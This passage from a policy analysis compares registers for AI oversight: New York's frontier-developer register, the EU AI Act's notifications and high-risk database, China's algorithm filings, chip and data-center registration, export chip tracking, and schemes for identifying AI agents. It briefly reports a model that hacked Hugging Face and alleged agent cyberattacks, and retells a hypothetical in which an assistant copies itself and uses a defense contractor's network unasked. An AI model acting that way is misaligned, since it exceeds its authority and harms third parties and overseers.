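Supporters of these laws regard them as a first step. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a research institute that generally favors light regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues value SB 53 for producing evidence that can guide later policy. They add that California must get better at evaluating models and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. That information is hard to get when the state's definition excludes a case like Hugging Face.

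### Notification in the European Union

The EU registers models rather than companies. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer's two-week notice to the European Commission must include the information needed to show that the model has met the 10^25 compute threshold. New York does not request evidence about compute. The Commission can also ask for technical documentation and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million, several hundred times New York's penalty for a first violation.

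The same article requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It sets no deadline for the first version and doesn't specify what an entry should contain. Without a published list, outsiders can't distinguish a model that the Commission has exempted from one whose developer never notified the Commission. A list of names would be enough to solve that problem, and the name of a model on sale is already public.

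### China's filing system

China has required private firms to file details of their algorithms for longer than any other country. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, cover services that could influence public opinion or mobilize large numbers of people. A firm has ten working days after launching such a service to file the type of algorithm, where it is used, a self-assessment and the text it proposes to publish. Later rules extended filing to generative AI, and by the end of 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had announced 302 completed filings for generative services.

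China's system has an advantage over the American laws because the regulator can keep a product off the market, which hurts a firm far more than paying $1,000 a day. That probably gives China good coverage of popular services, although the count of completed filings doesn't show how many firms never filed. The definition of which services must file is also vague. Almost any chatbot with enough users could influence public opinion, so a cautious firm would file, and the regulator keeps wide discretion over firms that don't.

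The generative AI rules do not apply to models that a firm develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. A model like the one that hacked Hugging Face could therefore remain outside the system until its release. China's register is powerful, but it covers unreleased models less well than New York's, where developers must at least summarize the risks of internal use every three months.

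Outsiders see little of what firms file, and researchers can't download even the public part for analysis. China's system is therefore strong evidence that a state can make companies file, but weak evidence that the filings are accurate or make models safer. The Chinese regulator is looking for politically unwelcome content as well as technical danger, so a system that serves its purposes well might do little to serve New York's.

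### Public or confidential filings

The case for confidentiality is strongest for unreleased models. A quarterly summary might reveal that a company has a model with unusual hacking skills and that its safeguards don't yet work. Publishing that would alert competitors to the model and help thieves choose a target. An accurate incident report can also help someone exploit a security weakness before the company has fixed it.

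Secrecy might also make companies more candid. An engineer who has 72 hours to explain a failure will probably write more freely if the report won't be made public. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, even after the office has passed them to another agency. It appears to exempt the quarterly summaries too, but the clause refers to the wrong section of the act, so someone requesting the summaries could challenge that exemption.

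But a lawyer would advise caution even if the reports stay private, because the act tells the office to consider sending them to the attorney general, who can sue the company for millions of dollars. The Hugging Face incident also counts against the idea that companies will speak only in private, since OpenAI disclosed it publicly when California's law did not require a report. One company's choice doesn't prove much, particularly when the victim could have revealed the attack itself, but it suggests that disclosure is less damaging than companies' lawyers might claim.

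The main argument against confidentiality is that nobody can check whether DIGIT understands the reports it receives and acts on them. Journalists can't request the reports, and legislators will get only "anonymized and aggregated information" in a yearly report that begins in 2028. With five to ten companies on the register, anonymizing that yearly report may mean removing almost everything of interest. A statement that two incidents occurred would not help a hospital decide whether to keep using a particular model.

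Other regulators could act as a partial check. New York's office may share reports with government bodies elsewhere, and Narayan suggests that states use a platform on which financial regulators already exchange confidential information. Sharing reports would help a state such as California learn about incidents that its own law doesn't cover, and would make it harder for a company to give two states different accounts of the same event. It would also increase the risk of leaks, but only modestly, since the readers would be a handful of trained officials in three states.

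New York could also apply its own redaction rule to incident reports. The company's name, the date and the type of incident would become public once the immediate danger had passed, and the fuller account would follow after a year or so. A reason would be given for anything still kept secret. The quarterly summaries should stay confidential longer, at least until the company releases or abandons the model, but the office could publish a table showing which companies had filed them and whether they were on time, since that would disclose nothing about any model.

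## Registering computing power

Hardware records could help New York's officials check a developer's claim that its model used just under 10^26 operations, because that many operations require many thousands of AI chips.

Chips are easier to register than software. An analyst can build a model that never appears in an agency's contracts, whereas an AI chip has a serial number and can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Nvidia and a few other companies design nearly all the leading chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. Large clusters are also hard to hide because they need so much electricity. An Nvidia H100 uses roughly 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, so a cluster of 100,000 would need about 130 megawatts before counting cooling. Its owner would have to arrange that supply with an electricity company long before switching the cluster on.

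Officials can also check the register against manufacturers' sales records. Suppose chipmakers had shipped a million AI chips to buyers in one country, and the registered clusters there contained 850,000. Officials would know that 150,000 were unaccounted for and could start by asking the buyers about them. Some of the missing chips might be in storage, scrapped or resold, but officials could still estimate the register's coverage, which no city has done for its algorithm register.

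### Possible units of registration

A government could register computing power in at least five ways.

| Unit | What an entry could reveal | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Owner and approximate location | Whether the chip is running, and for whom |
| Cluster | Number of chips and top speed | Who uses the cluster and for what |
| Data center | Owner, address and electricity use | Often the machines inside, which may belong to tenants |
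| Cloud customer | Who rents chips, how many and for how long | Chips rented elsewhere or owned by the customer |
| Training run | Total operations and the resulting model | Computing power used to run the model afterward |

A chip register would have by far the most entries, and officials could check it against sales records. A register of training runs would have few entries and the most useful information, but developers would supply nearly all of it. A government that wants to check their figures needs at least two of the five registers and a way to link them.

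### The US attempt

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used two of these units. Companies had to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. They also had to report any cluster in a single data center that could perform 10^20 operations a second. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) explains that the order told the Commerce Department to collect the information under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government survey industries important to national defense.

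The White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel AI developers to submit reports, including safety test results. The Commerce Department did not publish the filings, so outsiders can't tell how complete they were.

In September 2024 the department proposed making this a regular duty. Companies would have had to report every quarter on the models and clusters above the thresholds, including their plans for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). They would also have had to answer follow-up questions from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

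This was a better design for oversight than New York's register because officials would have heard about a large training run before it began, and they could have compared a developer's account of its models with its account of its hardware. However, both accounts would have come from companies with an interest in looking good, and a developer that rented its chips might have had no cluster of its own to report.

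Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The proposal was based on both the order and the Defense Production Act, so the revocation removed the president's instruction but did not change the statute. It left the United States with no federal register of frontier training runs or large clusters. The nearest substitutes are state laws that register or regulate developers.

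In January 2024, Commerce had also proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks came from an order Trump signed in January 2021, and Biden's order added the reports on AI training. Commerce had not finalized this rule either by the time Trump revoked Biden's order.

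Identity checks would have addressed a gap, since a developer can train a frontier model entirely on rented chips. They would have worked best against customers who rented all their chips from one American company under their own names. A customer could still have divided the work among several providers or rented through an American subsidiary. The cloud company would also have had to judge what customers were using the chips for, which it may not be able to see.

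### Europe's register of data centers

The closest working example of a facility register is the European Union's database of data centers, which the EU created to monitor energy and water use. Every data center with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report each year, except those that serve only defense or civil protection. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, 500 kilowatts is enough for about 385 H100s, which together have less than a two-hundredth of the computing power in the American cluster threshold.

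The first reports were due by September 15, 2024. By June 2025, 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centers (35 percent) had reported, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025). Germany accounted for 335 of the 770. The study had no usable data from six countries, including Czechia and Romania, and Sweden supplied reports from only seven of its estimated 103 data centers.

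The 35 percent figure is a poor measure of compliance because it includes data centers that didn't have to report. Only 608 of the 770 that reported were known to be above the threshold, and nobody knows how many of the others were. The compliance rate would be 28 percent if all 2,199 data centers were above the threshold and 55 percent if only half were. The estimate of 2,199 may also be too low, because it came mainly from a commercial directory that operators join voluntarily. The Dutch auditors had the same difficulty with algorithms.

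No country could give the Commission's consultants a full count of its data centers. Data centers have electricity meters and are large enough to find easily, but a government still has to assign someone to look for them. The count fell short partly because Germany and the Netherlands missed the deadline for sending their data and Ireland struggled to set up a collection system. The reporting form was also a problem, since three-quarters of the 71 people who rated it at a workshop found it difficult or fairly difficult to use.

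#### Unreliable and missing answers

Most data centers that reported filled in the main fields. Nearly 97 percent gave a usable figure for total energy consumption, but only 73 percent did so for the temperature of their waste heat. The consultants then checked whether each center's numbers were consistent. For example, dividing a center's annual energy use by its installed power gives the number of hours it would have run at full load. For 183 centers the result was implausible, typically below 50 hours or above 8,760, the number of hours in a year. The consultants considered the data from 76.8 percent of the centers reliable.

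These checks take little effort, but city registers could seldom use them because most of their fields contain words rather than numbers. They catch a misplaced decimal point or confused units, but they miss a false figure that is consistent with the others, and nobody visited the buildings to check for one.

The field for servers' computing capacity is the weakest for anyone interested in AI. According to the Commission's study, the measure may be too vague to capture servers built around graphics processors, the type of chip on which most AI models run. *Energy Efficiency Directive*, from the trade association EUDCA, states that operators had to report only equipment installed after June 6, 2024. A data center full of older AI chips could therefore comply without reporting them.

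Ownership is a bigger problem than the wording of the form. More than half the reporting centers were colocation sites, where a landlord provides space, power and cooling for other companies' machines. The landlord may not know what those machines can do, and its contracts may forbid it to share what it knows. Similarly, New York City's Department of Buildings could not name the AI tools its private inspectors used. Some operators wanted the EU to drop questions about customers' equipment. That would make the form easier to complete but remove most of its value for overseeing AI. It would be better to require the machines' owners to report them.

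More Dutch data centers reported in the second round, but coverage was still incomplete. Reports covered 104 data centers, up from 80, while estimates of the country's total ranged from 184 to 289, according to Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025). Of the 104, 27 percent gave no figures for energy use. These centers had 48 percent of the floor space, so they were on average about two and a half times as large as those that gave figures. The energy data therefore represent smaller data centers better than larger ones.

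#### Confidentiality by default

The public sees very little of what data centers report to the EU. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, traced this to early 2024, when Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope each suggested the same new article during a consultation. The Commission added it almost word for word. Under the final text, the Commission and national governments must keep "all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres" confidential, and they publish only totals for larger areas.

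The Commission replied that its proposal had always included confidentiality. According to people close to the matter, it also feared that operators would stop reporting if their figures became public. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause might break EU transparency rules, and one argued that officials should decide case by case what to protect. *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026) reports that 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to remove the clause.

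The fear that publication would discourage reporting isn't persuasive, because reporting is mandatory and many operators failed to report even when their data was kept confidential. Fines would address non-reporting more directly. Some details, such as a tenant's server capacity, may deserve protection, but a data center's name and town rarely do. Publishing only those two details would let residents and journalists point out missing data centers, which is the easiest check available.

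Some information about individual data centers should soon become public. Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme* reports that the Commission approved a rating scheme in September 2026, subject to a two-month review by the European Parliament and the member states. Under the July draft, each data center would get a public label from August 2027, with grades from A to G for energy and water efficiency. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) notes that the EU would consider auditing some of the data or rating the performance of the computing equipment only in a later review, due by the end of 2028.

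The EU's law on data centers is not connected to the AI Act. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) describes the data center law as focused on sustainability and says the AI Act does not address computing. A developer notifies one part of the Commission that its model has passed 10^25 operations, while the operator of the building reports its electricity use to a different database. The two filings share no reference that officials could use to match them.

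### Tracking chips after export

American proposals in 2026 mostly concern the location of exported chips. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have repeatedly evaded the restrictions. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. If each performed 10^15 operations a second, they would be enough for four clusters at the threshold in Biden's order.

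The government has also struggled to settle its wider export policy. BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls* reports that in May 2025 Commerce stopped enforcing a framework of worldwide chip licenses it had published four months earlier. In March 2026 Commerce withdrew a draft of another global licensing rule. License applications would have given officials a record of who was buying chips and where they planned to install them.

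The main bill is the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where exported chips are. The draft allows facility inspections, statements by the companies or electronic location checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026. In mid-November Congress was still considering whether to include it in the annual defense bill, whose final text was due in December.

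The electronic method is called ping-based verification. A trusted server at a known location sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make the signal travel faster. The check can therefore show that a chip is not on another continent, but it can't identify the building.

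A missing reply is harder to interpret because, like a blank field in a city register, it can have several causes. The chip may be broken, switched off or in a smuggler's warehouse. *Tracking AI Chips*, a study from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, therefore expects location checks to generate leads for inspectors rather than settle cases. It describes the cost as feasible but "non-trivial" and argues that the method's limitations have received too little attention.

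CSET also recommends that a single body know where each chip is supposed to be, even after the chip has changed owners several times. That body could be the government, the chip's designer or a trusted third party. It would in effect keep a chip register. The register matters more than the choice of technology, because a location check is useful only if someone has a record of where the chip should be.

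The industry disputes whether the checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that attackers could exploit the tracking feature. This risk deserves more weight than the doubts about feasibility, because the chips also run important systems in allied countries.

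Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's text of the bill refers to "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice. A company that knows the date can move chips in or out beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the same weakness would affect any register with announced inspections. Tips from insiders could help, and in May 2026 the Senate passed a separate bill to reward whistleblowers who report chip smuggling (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

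The committee's text of the Chip Security Act covers chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. Even if it passes, it would not create a general register of computing power, because it would not apply to clusters in the United States, where the leading American developers do much of their training.

### A training run at three sites

Suppose an American developer trains a trillion-parameter model with 1.2×10^26 operations on 150,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second. It owns 60,000 chips in Ohio, rents 60,000 from an American cloud company in Texas, and keeps 30,000 of its own in a colocation center in Spain. If the chips average 40 percent of their top speed, together they perform 6×10^19 operations a second and finish training in two million seconds, or about 23 days.

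The sites don't need a particularly fast connection. Each can train its own copy of the model and occasionally exchange updates with the others, though this makes training somewhat less efficient. At two bytes per parameter, a full set of updates is two trillion bytes, which takes 80 seconds to send at 200 gigabits a second. Sending one every hour would take about 2 percent of the time. The 2024 proposal would not have counted sites linked at that speed as one cluster, because it required links of at least 300 gigabits a second.

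| Register or proposal | What it would contain about this run |
|---|---|
| 2024 US proposal, model reports | The whole run, because it exceeds 10^26 operations |
| 2024 US proposal, cluster reports | Nothing, because each site is below 10^20 operations a second |
| 2024 US proposal, cloud customers | Nothing, because the customer is American |
| New York's register | The developer's name, if its revenue is high enough |
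| EU AI Act notice | The model, if the developer offers it in the EU |
| EU data-center database | The Spanish building's energy use, but not the tenant's training run |
| Chip Security Act | Evidence that the 30,000 exported chips are still in or near Spain |

Only the developer's own reports about its models would describe the whole run. If the developer were a foreign company, the American model report might not be required either, since the proposal covered "U.S. persons". The cloud company in Texas would then have to identify its customer, but it would know of only 40 percent of the run, or 4.8×10^25 operations.

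Officials could connect these records if the developer had to name every site it used for a registered model and each site had to name its largest customers. McKernon and colleagues' proposed model registry would partly connect them by recording the total capacity of the clusters and the name of any cloud provider. If it also recorded the start and end dates of the run, officials could check the developer's reported computing total against the hardware's capacity.

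### Checking a developer's figures against its hardware

At full speed, the 150,000 chips would have performed 3×10^26 operations in 23 days. If the developer reported only 10^25, it would be claiming to have used about 3 percent of its hardware's capacity, and officials would have good reason to ask why it used so little. But a claim of 9×10^25 would imply 30 percent, which is believable. The true figure was 40 percent, and the difference determines whether the model counts as a frontier model in New York. Hardware records can therefore expose a large understatement, but an auditor would need the training logs to settle a close case.

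The logs would also record how the chips were used. The lack of this information is the most serious gap in any list of hardware, because the same cluster can train a frontier model, answer questions from millions of chatbot users or simulate the climate. An owner may switch between these uses within a day, so a "purpose" field updated once a year would soon be out of date. City registers at least begin with a system's purpose, even if agencies describe it badly.

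A hardware register does have one advantage over any threshold based on training, because it also covers the chips developers use to run finished models. Officials would know which companies could run thousands of copies of a capable model at once, even a model trained below the threshold.

Definitions would cause trouble again, though less than in New York's argument about spreadsheets. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Biden's order didn't specify which to count, so a cluster might have reached its threshold with 50,000 chips if 8-bit operations counted, or 100,000 if 16-bit ones did. The order also set the minimum speed of the links within a cluster at 100 gigabits a second, a third of the figure in the later proposal. Engineers can settle such questions by adding one more number to the rule. Getting landlords, tenants and cloud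 companies to disclose who is using the chips will be much harder, because each knows only part of the answer and has customers who would prefer to keep it private.

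## Registering high-risk uses and AI agents

Like city registers, the European Union's database of high-risk AI systems is based on how AI is used, which a list of chips can't show. It will cover 27 countries, and the companies that sell the systems will have to register as well as the public bodies that use them.

### Who registers and what they file

The AI Act distinguishes between a provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 49*, the official text of the registration rule as amended in July 2026, requires providers to register themselves and their systems before sale or first use. This duty covers systems for the sensitive areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education, welfare and policing. A public authority that uses one of these systems must also register, find the system in the database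 and record its own use.

Private deployers don't have to register, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. So residents will be able to find out which product a city's welfare office uses to assess claims, but not which banks use a particular product to assess loans. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, go into national registers instead. AI safety components in products such as medical devices can also be high-risk under the Act, but that alone doesn't put them in the database.

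The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists the registration fields. A closed part of the database covers law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, and uses a shorter form.

| Entry | Who files it | Public part | Closed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk system | Provider | 13 fields, including purpose, data used, operating logic and instructions for use | 7 fields, without the data, logic or instructions |
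| System judged not high-risk | Provider | 7 fields, including purpose and the legal condition the provider relies on | 6 fields, without the condition |
| Use of a high-risk system | Public deployer | 5 fields, including summaries of the rights and data protection assessments | 3 fields, without the summaries |

The public form improves on most government registers because EU deployers must summarize what their fundamental rights assessment found. The Dutch municipality that used the Avola benefits software could simply report that its assessment was complete, without describing the findings. The EU form has no fields for error rates or how to contest a decision, although providers must attach instructions for use, which should state the system's accuracy. Under the European Commission's *Article 71*, the public part is meant to be machine-readable, so researchers should be able to count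 blank answers as they did in the US inventory.

Only the Commission and certain national authorities can read the closed part. The police have a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a public description of the data behind a border-screening tool could help smugglers avoid it. But the public will never see the closed entries, so this doesn't explain why they leave out descriptions of the data and operating logic, and the findings on fundamental rights. A regulator can request the documents separately, but it will have little information for choosing which police tools to examine.

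### The delay and the trial database

Registration was due to begin in August 2026, but the technical standards that providers needed and the national authorities that would supervise them were both late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, therefore postponed the high-risk rules. The new date is December 2, 2027 for the areas in Annex III, which is the date that matters for the database, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

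The Omnibus postponed the sections of the Act that classify systems as high-risk and set out providers' duties, but the registration rule is in a different section. The article that establishes the database took effect on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 71*. The EU therefore has a legal basis for the database, but providers don't appear to have to register anything in it until December 2027.

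In August 2026 the European Commission had a trial version of the database online, marked "POC", presumably for "proof of concept". Its *High-risk AI systems* page listed 23 systems, which appear to be test data. For one of them, the field for the information the system uses contained only "ABC". The *Deployments* page listed 22 uses, one of them by a "Demo Deployer". Test entries can't show how companies and agencies will behave, but the trial form evidently accepted a meaningless answer in an important field. On the home page, *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*, the Commission promises "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU". Even a complete database couldn't provide that, because it will omit most private uses and everything outside the listed areas.

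Systems already in use get longer to comply. If a system is on the market before December 2, 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A city that starts scoring welfare claims in November 2027 could therefore stay out of the database for another 32 months, while a city that starts in mid-December must register before it starts.

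Products for private buyers have no final date for registration. The grace period applies to a whole type and model, so a vendor that has lawfully sold one copy of a hiring tool can keep selling the same design to employers without registering it. Vendors rarely leave software unchanged for long, which should limit this gap, but they will have a reason to call each update minor.

### How a provider exempts its own system

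A system in a listed area isn't always high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision. At least one of four conditions must hold:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
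- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The provider must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale and must still register the system, according to the article's text as reproduced by activeMind.legal. A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption, as *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, explains. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behavior or performance at work.

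How software for handling job applications is classified depends heavily on the provider's judgment. If the software copies qualifications from each CV into a table, the provider can plausibly call that a narrow procedural task. Freshfields' summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of such a task. If the software ranks the applicants, it clearly influences who gets an interview. A tool that only removes CVs without a required qualification is harder to classify. Its provider might call this clerical work, but an applicant whose foreign degree has an unfamiliar name could lose the job because of it. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) come with a list of practical examples, which should help with common cases.

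In November 2025 the Commission proposed that exempt systems should no longer need an entry. The European Parliament and the member states refused, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, but they agreed to simplify the form, which now has seven fields instead of nine. One deleted field was for a short summary of why the system was not high-risk, according to the original wording in Statewatch's *Annex II*. The other was for the countries where the provider had offered the system.

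The public will therefore see which of the four conditions a provider relied on, but not why the provider thought it applied. A Spanish regulator also can't filter the exempt systems to find those on sale in Spain. In the preamble to the Omnibus, the EU defends the shorter form as proportionate, because these systems pose little risk and national authorities can still request the full assessment. That is a weak reason for deleting the summary, since a provider that has already written the assessment could summarize it in a few minutes. Critics of New York's task force had asked for a public list of exclusions with reasons, while the EU will now publish its list without the reasons.

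There are good reasons to let providers classify their own systems. They know what a system does before anyone else, and an authority that had to classify every system in Europe, including document sorters, would spend most of its time on harmless ones. Providers also risk a fine if they misclassify a system to escape the rules.

The argument against letting providers assess their own systems is that they save a lot of work by concluding that a system is exempt. A provider of a high-risk system has duties on testing, data quality and human oversight, while a provider of an exempt one must complete an internal assessment and a short form. Peljto and colleagues cite a related warning from Busuioc, Curtin and Almada that providers can manipulate disclosure when they control what others can see. The 2025 proposal for a German register would also cover systems below the high-risk threshold, so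 the label would matter less, at least for transparency.

Self-classification seems acceptable as a first step if someone regularly checks a sample of the results. The Act gives authorities the power to do this but lets them decide how often.

### Rule-based tools and simple statistics

Before judging the risk, a provider has to decide whether its tool is AI. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that the Act doesn't cover every automated decision system. The Commission's guidelines on the definition exclude linear and logistic regression but include expert systems, which apply human-written rules. According to Peljto and colleagues, the guidelines state that no list can settle every case. The Omnibus also gives "expert and knowledge-based systems" a code in its list of AI types, which confirms that a tool can count as AI without learning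 from data.

Suppose a welfare office uses logistic regression to estimate the chance that a claim contains an error. It calculates

x = −3 + 2a + b

where a is 1 if a payslip is missing and b is 1 if the claimant has recently moved. Otherwise each is 0. It then converts x into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−x). The result is about 5 percent for a claim with neither feature, 12 percent for a recent move, 27 percent for a missing payslip and 50 percent for both. If the office investigates every claim above 40 percent, it investigates exactly the claimants who have moved and have a payslip missing.

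A neural network could learn to select the same people, and a caseworker could select them by following a one-line written rule. The neural network would count as AI. Under the guidelines, the logistic regression would not, and the written rule would count only if it were part of something resembling an expert system. A claimant would face the same investigation in all three cases, but the database might record only the neural network.

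Pénicaud and the civil society group IA Ciudadana, whose work Peljto and colleagues cite, raise this concern about scoring and eligibility formulas. The problem is the same as with New York's dangerous spreadsheet, except that a vendor can now avoid many legal duties by choosing the simpler method. Staff can check simple methods by hand, so the EU may not mind encouraging them, but people still need to know when an office uses one. National registers that include ordinary algorithms, as the Dutch one does, could record the tools that the EU database leaves out.

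### General assistants without a fixed purpose

The database relies on a system's intended purpose, which the provider specifies. This works for a product that scores benefit claims. But the provider of a general assistant can truthfully say it is for writing, research and analysis, which are not listed areas, even though a customer could use it to rank job applicants.

When a customer uses a general system for a high-risk purpose, the Act treats the customer as the provider of a new high-risk system. Under the Omnibus, the original company must then help by supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and giving access for testing. It has no such duty if it has clearly specified that customers may not change its system into a high-risk one. Many companies will probably put this ban in their terms of service. Secure Privacy interprets the draft guidelines to mean that such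 a disclaimer fails if the company's marketing encourages the excluded uses.

A small employer or city department could unknowingly take on a provider's duties by typing a new instruction into an AI assistant, with no help from the company that built the assistant.

### Counting AI agents

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions, such as searching the web or running code, without a person approving each one. Besides having no fixed use, agents are hard to count. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A person lets an assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, sends small open-source agents to examine nearby access points, and coordinates with the home's smart speaker and an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI calls,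 because the home network has been using a defense contractor's connection. The small agents no longer exist, and no company recognizes the agent that approved one of the proposed routes.

This story has about five AI actors if we count products, more than twenty if we count running copies, and one if we count the people who asked for something. This is the individuation problem of deciding whether two running agents are one thing or two.

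Arbel and colleagues separate thin identity from thick identity. Thin identity connects each action to a responsible person or company, much as banks have to know who their customers are. Thick identity distinguishes agents from one another as actors with stable goals of their own. Arbel and colleagues think the law will have to discourage harmful behavior by penalizing agents directly, because people can't closely supervise agents that work for long periods. This would require thick identity, since penalizing the wrong agent wouldn't discourage the harmful behavior.

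A register mainly needs thin identity, which can be easy to establish. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, including the Hugging Face incident. The state alleges that the company endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. California knew whom to sue without having to settle how many agents there were. Thin identity is harder to establish in the internet story because several companies' agents worked together and some of them left no trace.

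Registering every running copy of an agent would be impractical. If a welfare office processed 500 claims a day and started one agent for each claim, and each agent made seventeen copies of itself, the office would run 9,000 agents a day, or 2.25 million in a year of 250 working days. Most would exist for only a few minutes.

#### Identifiers and legal entities for agents

One alternative is to give each running agent an identifier that others can look up, as Chan and colleagues suggested in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Software would create the identifiers, and the register would need to store only who is responsible for each group of identifiers. Arbel and colleagues think this kind of scheme could solve the problem of thin identity but not that of thick identity.

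Blycha and colleagues go further and would register each AI system as a legal object attached to at least one identified person or organization. The system would carry machine-readable legal terms that software checks each time the agent acts. They argue that existing technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a database, but not who is legally responsible for it. An independent registry would supply that information, and revoking an agent's authority would work as a legal "kill switch".

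Both schemes work only if other people's software refuses to deal with unregistered agents. Anyone can download a small model and run it without an identifier, and the agents most likely to cause trouble are the least likely to have one. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits and say it still needs testing in practice. They also believe that staff in most organizations already use agents without approval, though they offer no figures. If they are right, many organizations would leave agents out of a register because managers don't know about them.

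Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its legally valid actions would need a secure digital certificate traceable to its owners, however many copies of an agent had been involved. The agents in charge would need the A-corp's money and computing power to achieve their goals, so they would have a reason to share control only with agents they trusted. A-corps that chose badly would lose their resources and fail. Arbel and colleagues argue that the surviving A-corps would come to behave like single actors with consistent goals, which would achieve thick identity without anyone having to count copies.

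Governments could register A-corps easily because they already know how to register legal entities with owners. But the certificate is much more useful for contracts than for investigating harm. An agent needs a certificate to take out a loan in the A-corp's name, but not to guess the password on a neighbor's router. A careless or malicious agent could simply act without one, leaving investigators no better off than without the scheme. The argument about survival also depends on badly run A-corps failing, and they could do a lot of damage first. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge a broader worry that entities run by AI might gradually take power away from people.

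#### Tiers of registration

The EU's draft guidelines suggest a simpler way to count agents. According to Freshfields, the guidelines extend the high-risk classification to agents that coordinate through interconnected actions, and exempt only components that are separable and don't contribute to the high-risk purpose. Seventeen agents that jointly assess a benefit claim would therefore count as one system. Classifying agents by their shared purpose avoids having to define an agent, but it doesn't settle how to count agents with different owners that interact by chance.

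A register could have tiers, with one entry for the model, one for each agent product built on it, and one for each use with serious consequences for people. The entry for each use would name the organization responsible. Running copies of an agent would have no entries, but each would carry an identifier, and the organization would keep a log of what each copy did. Officials could request the log after an incident.

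Deployers would then have an incentive to describe their uses as minor, as providers do with the current exemption. The logs could also contain a lot of personal information, such as the full text of benefit claims, so they would need strict limits on access and storage. Even so, tiers would keep the register short enough for people to read, unlike any list of running agents.

### A city office that sorts benefit claims

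Suppose a European city starts using a general-purpose AI assistant in its benefits office in January 2028. Staff ask it to sort incoming claims into folders for housing, disability and child benefits. In March a manager adds an instruction to flag claims that look unlikely to succeed, so caseworkers can leave them until last. The city has bought nothing new, but the assistant now affects how long people wait for money and perhaps whether they get it.

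| What there is to record | January: sorting into folders | March: flagging weak claims |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The Commission's list of the largest models, if it qualifies | The same entry, with nothing about benefits |
| The assistant as a product | Probably no entry, because it has no listed purpose | Still no entry from the company that sells it |
| The city's use | Probably no entry | An entry from the city as provider and another as deployer, if it notices that its duties have changed |

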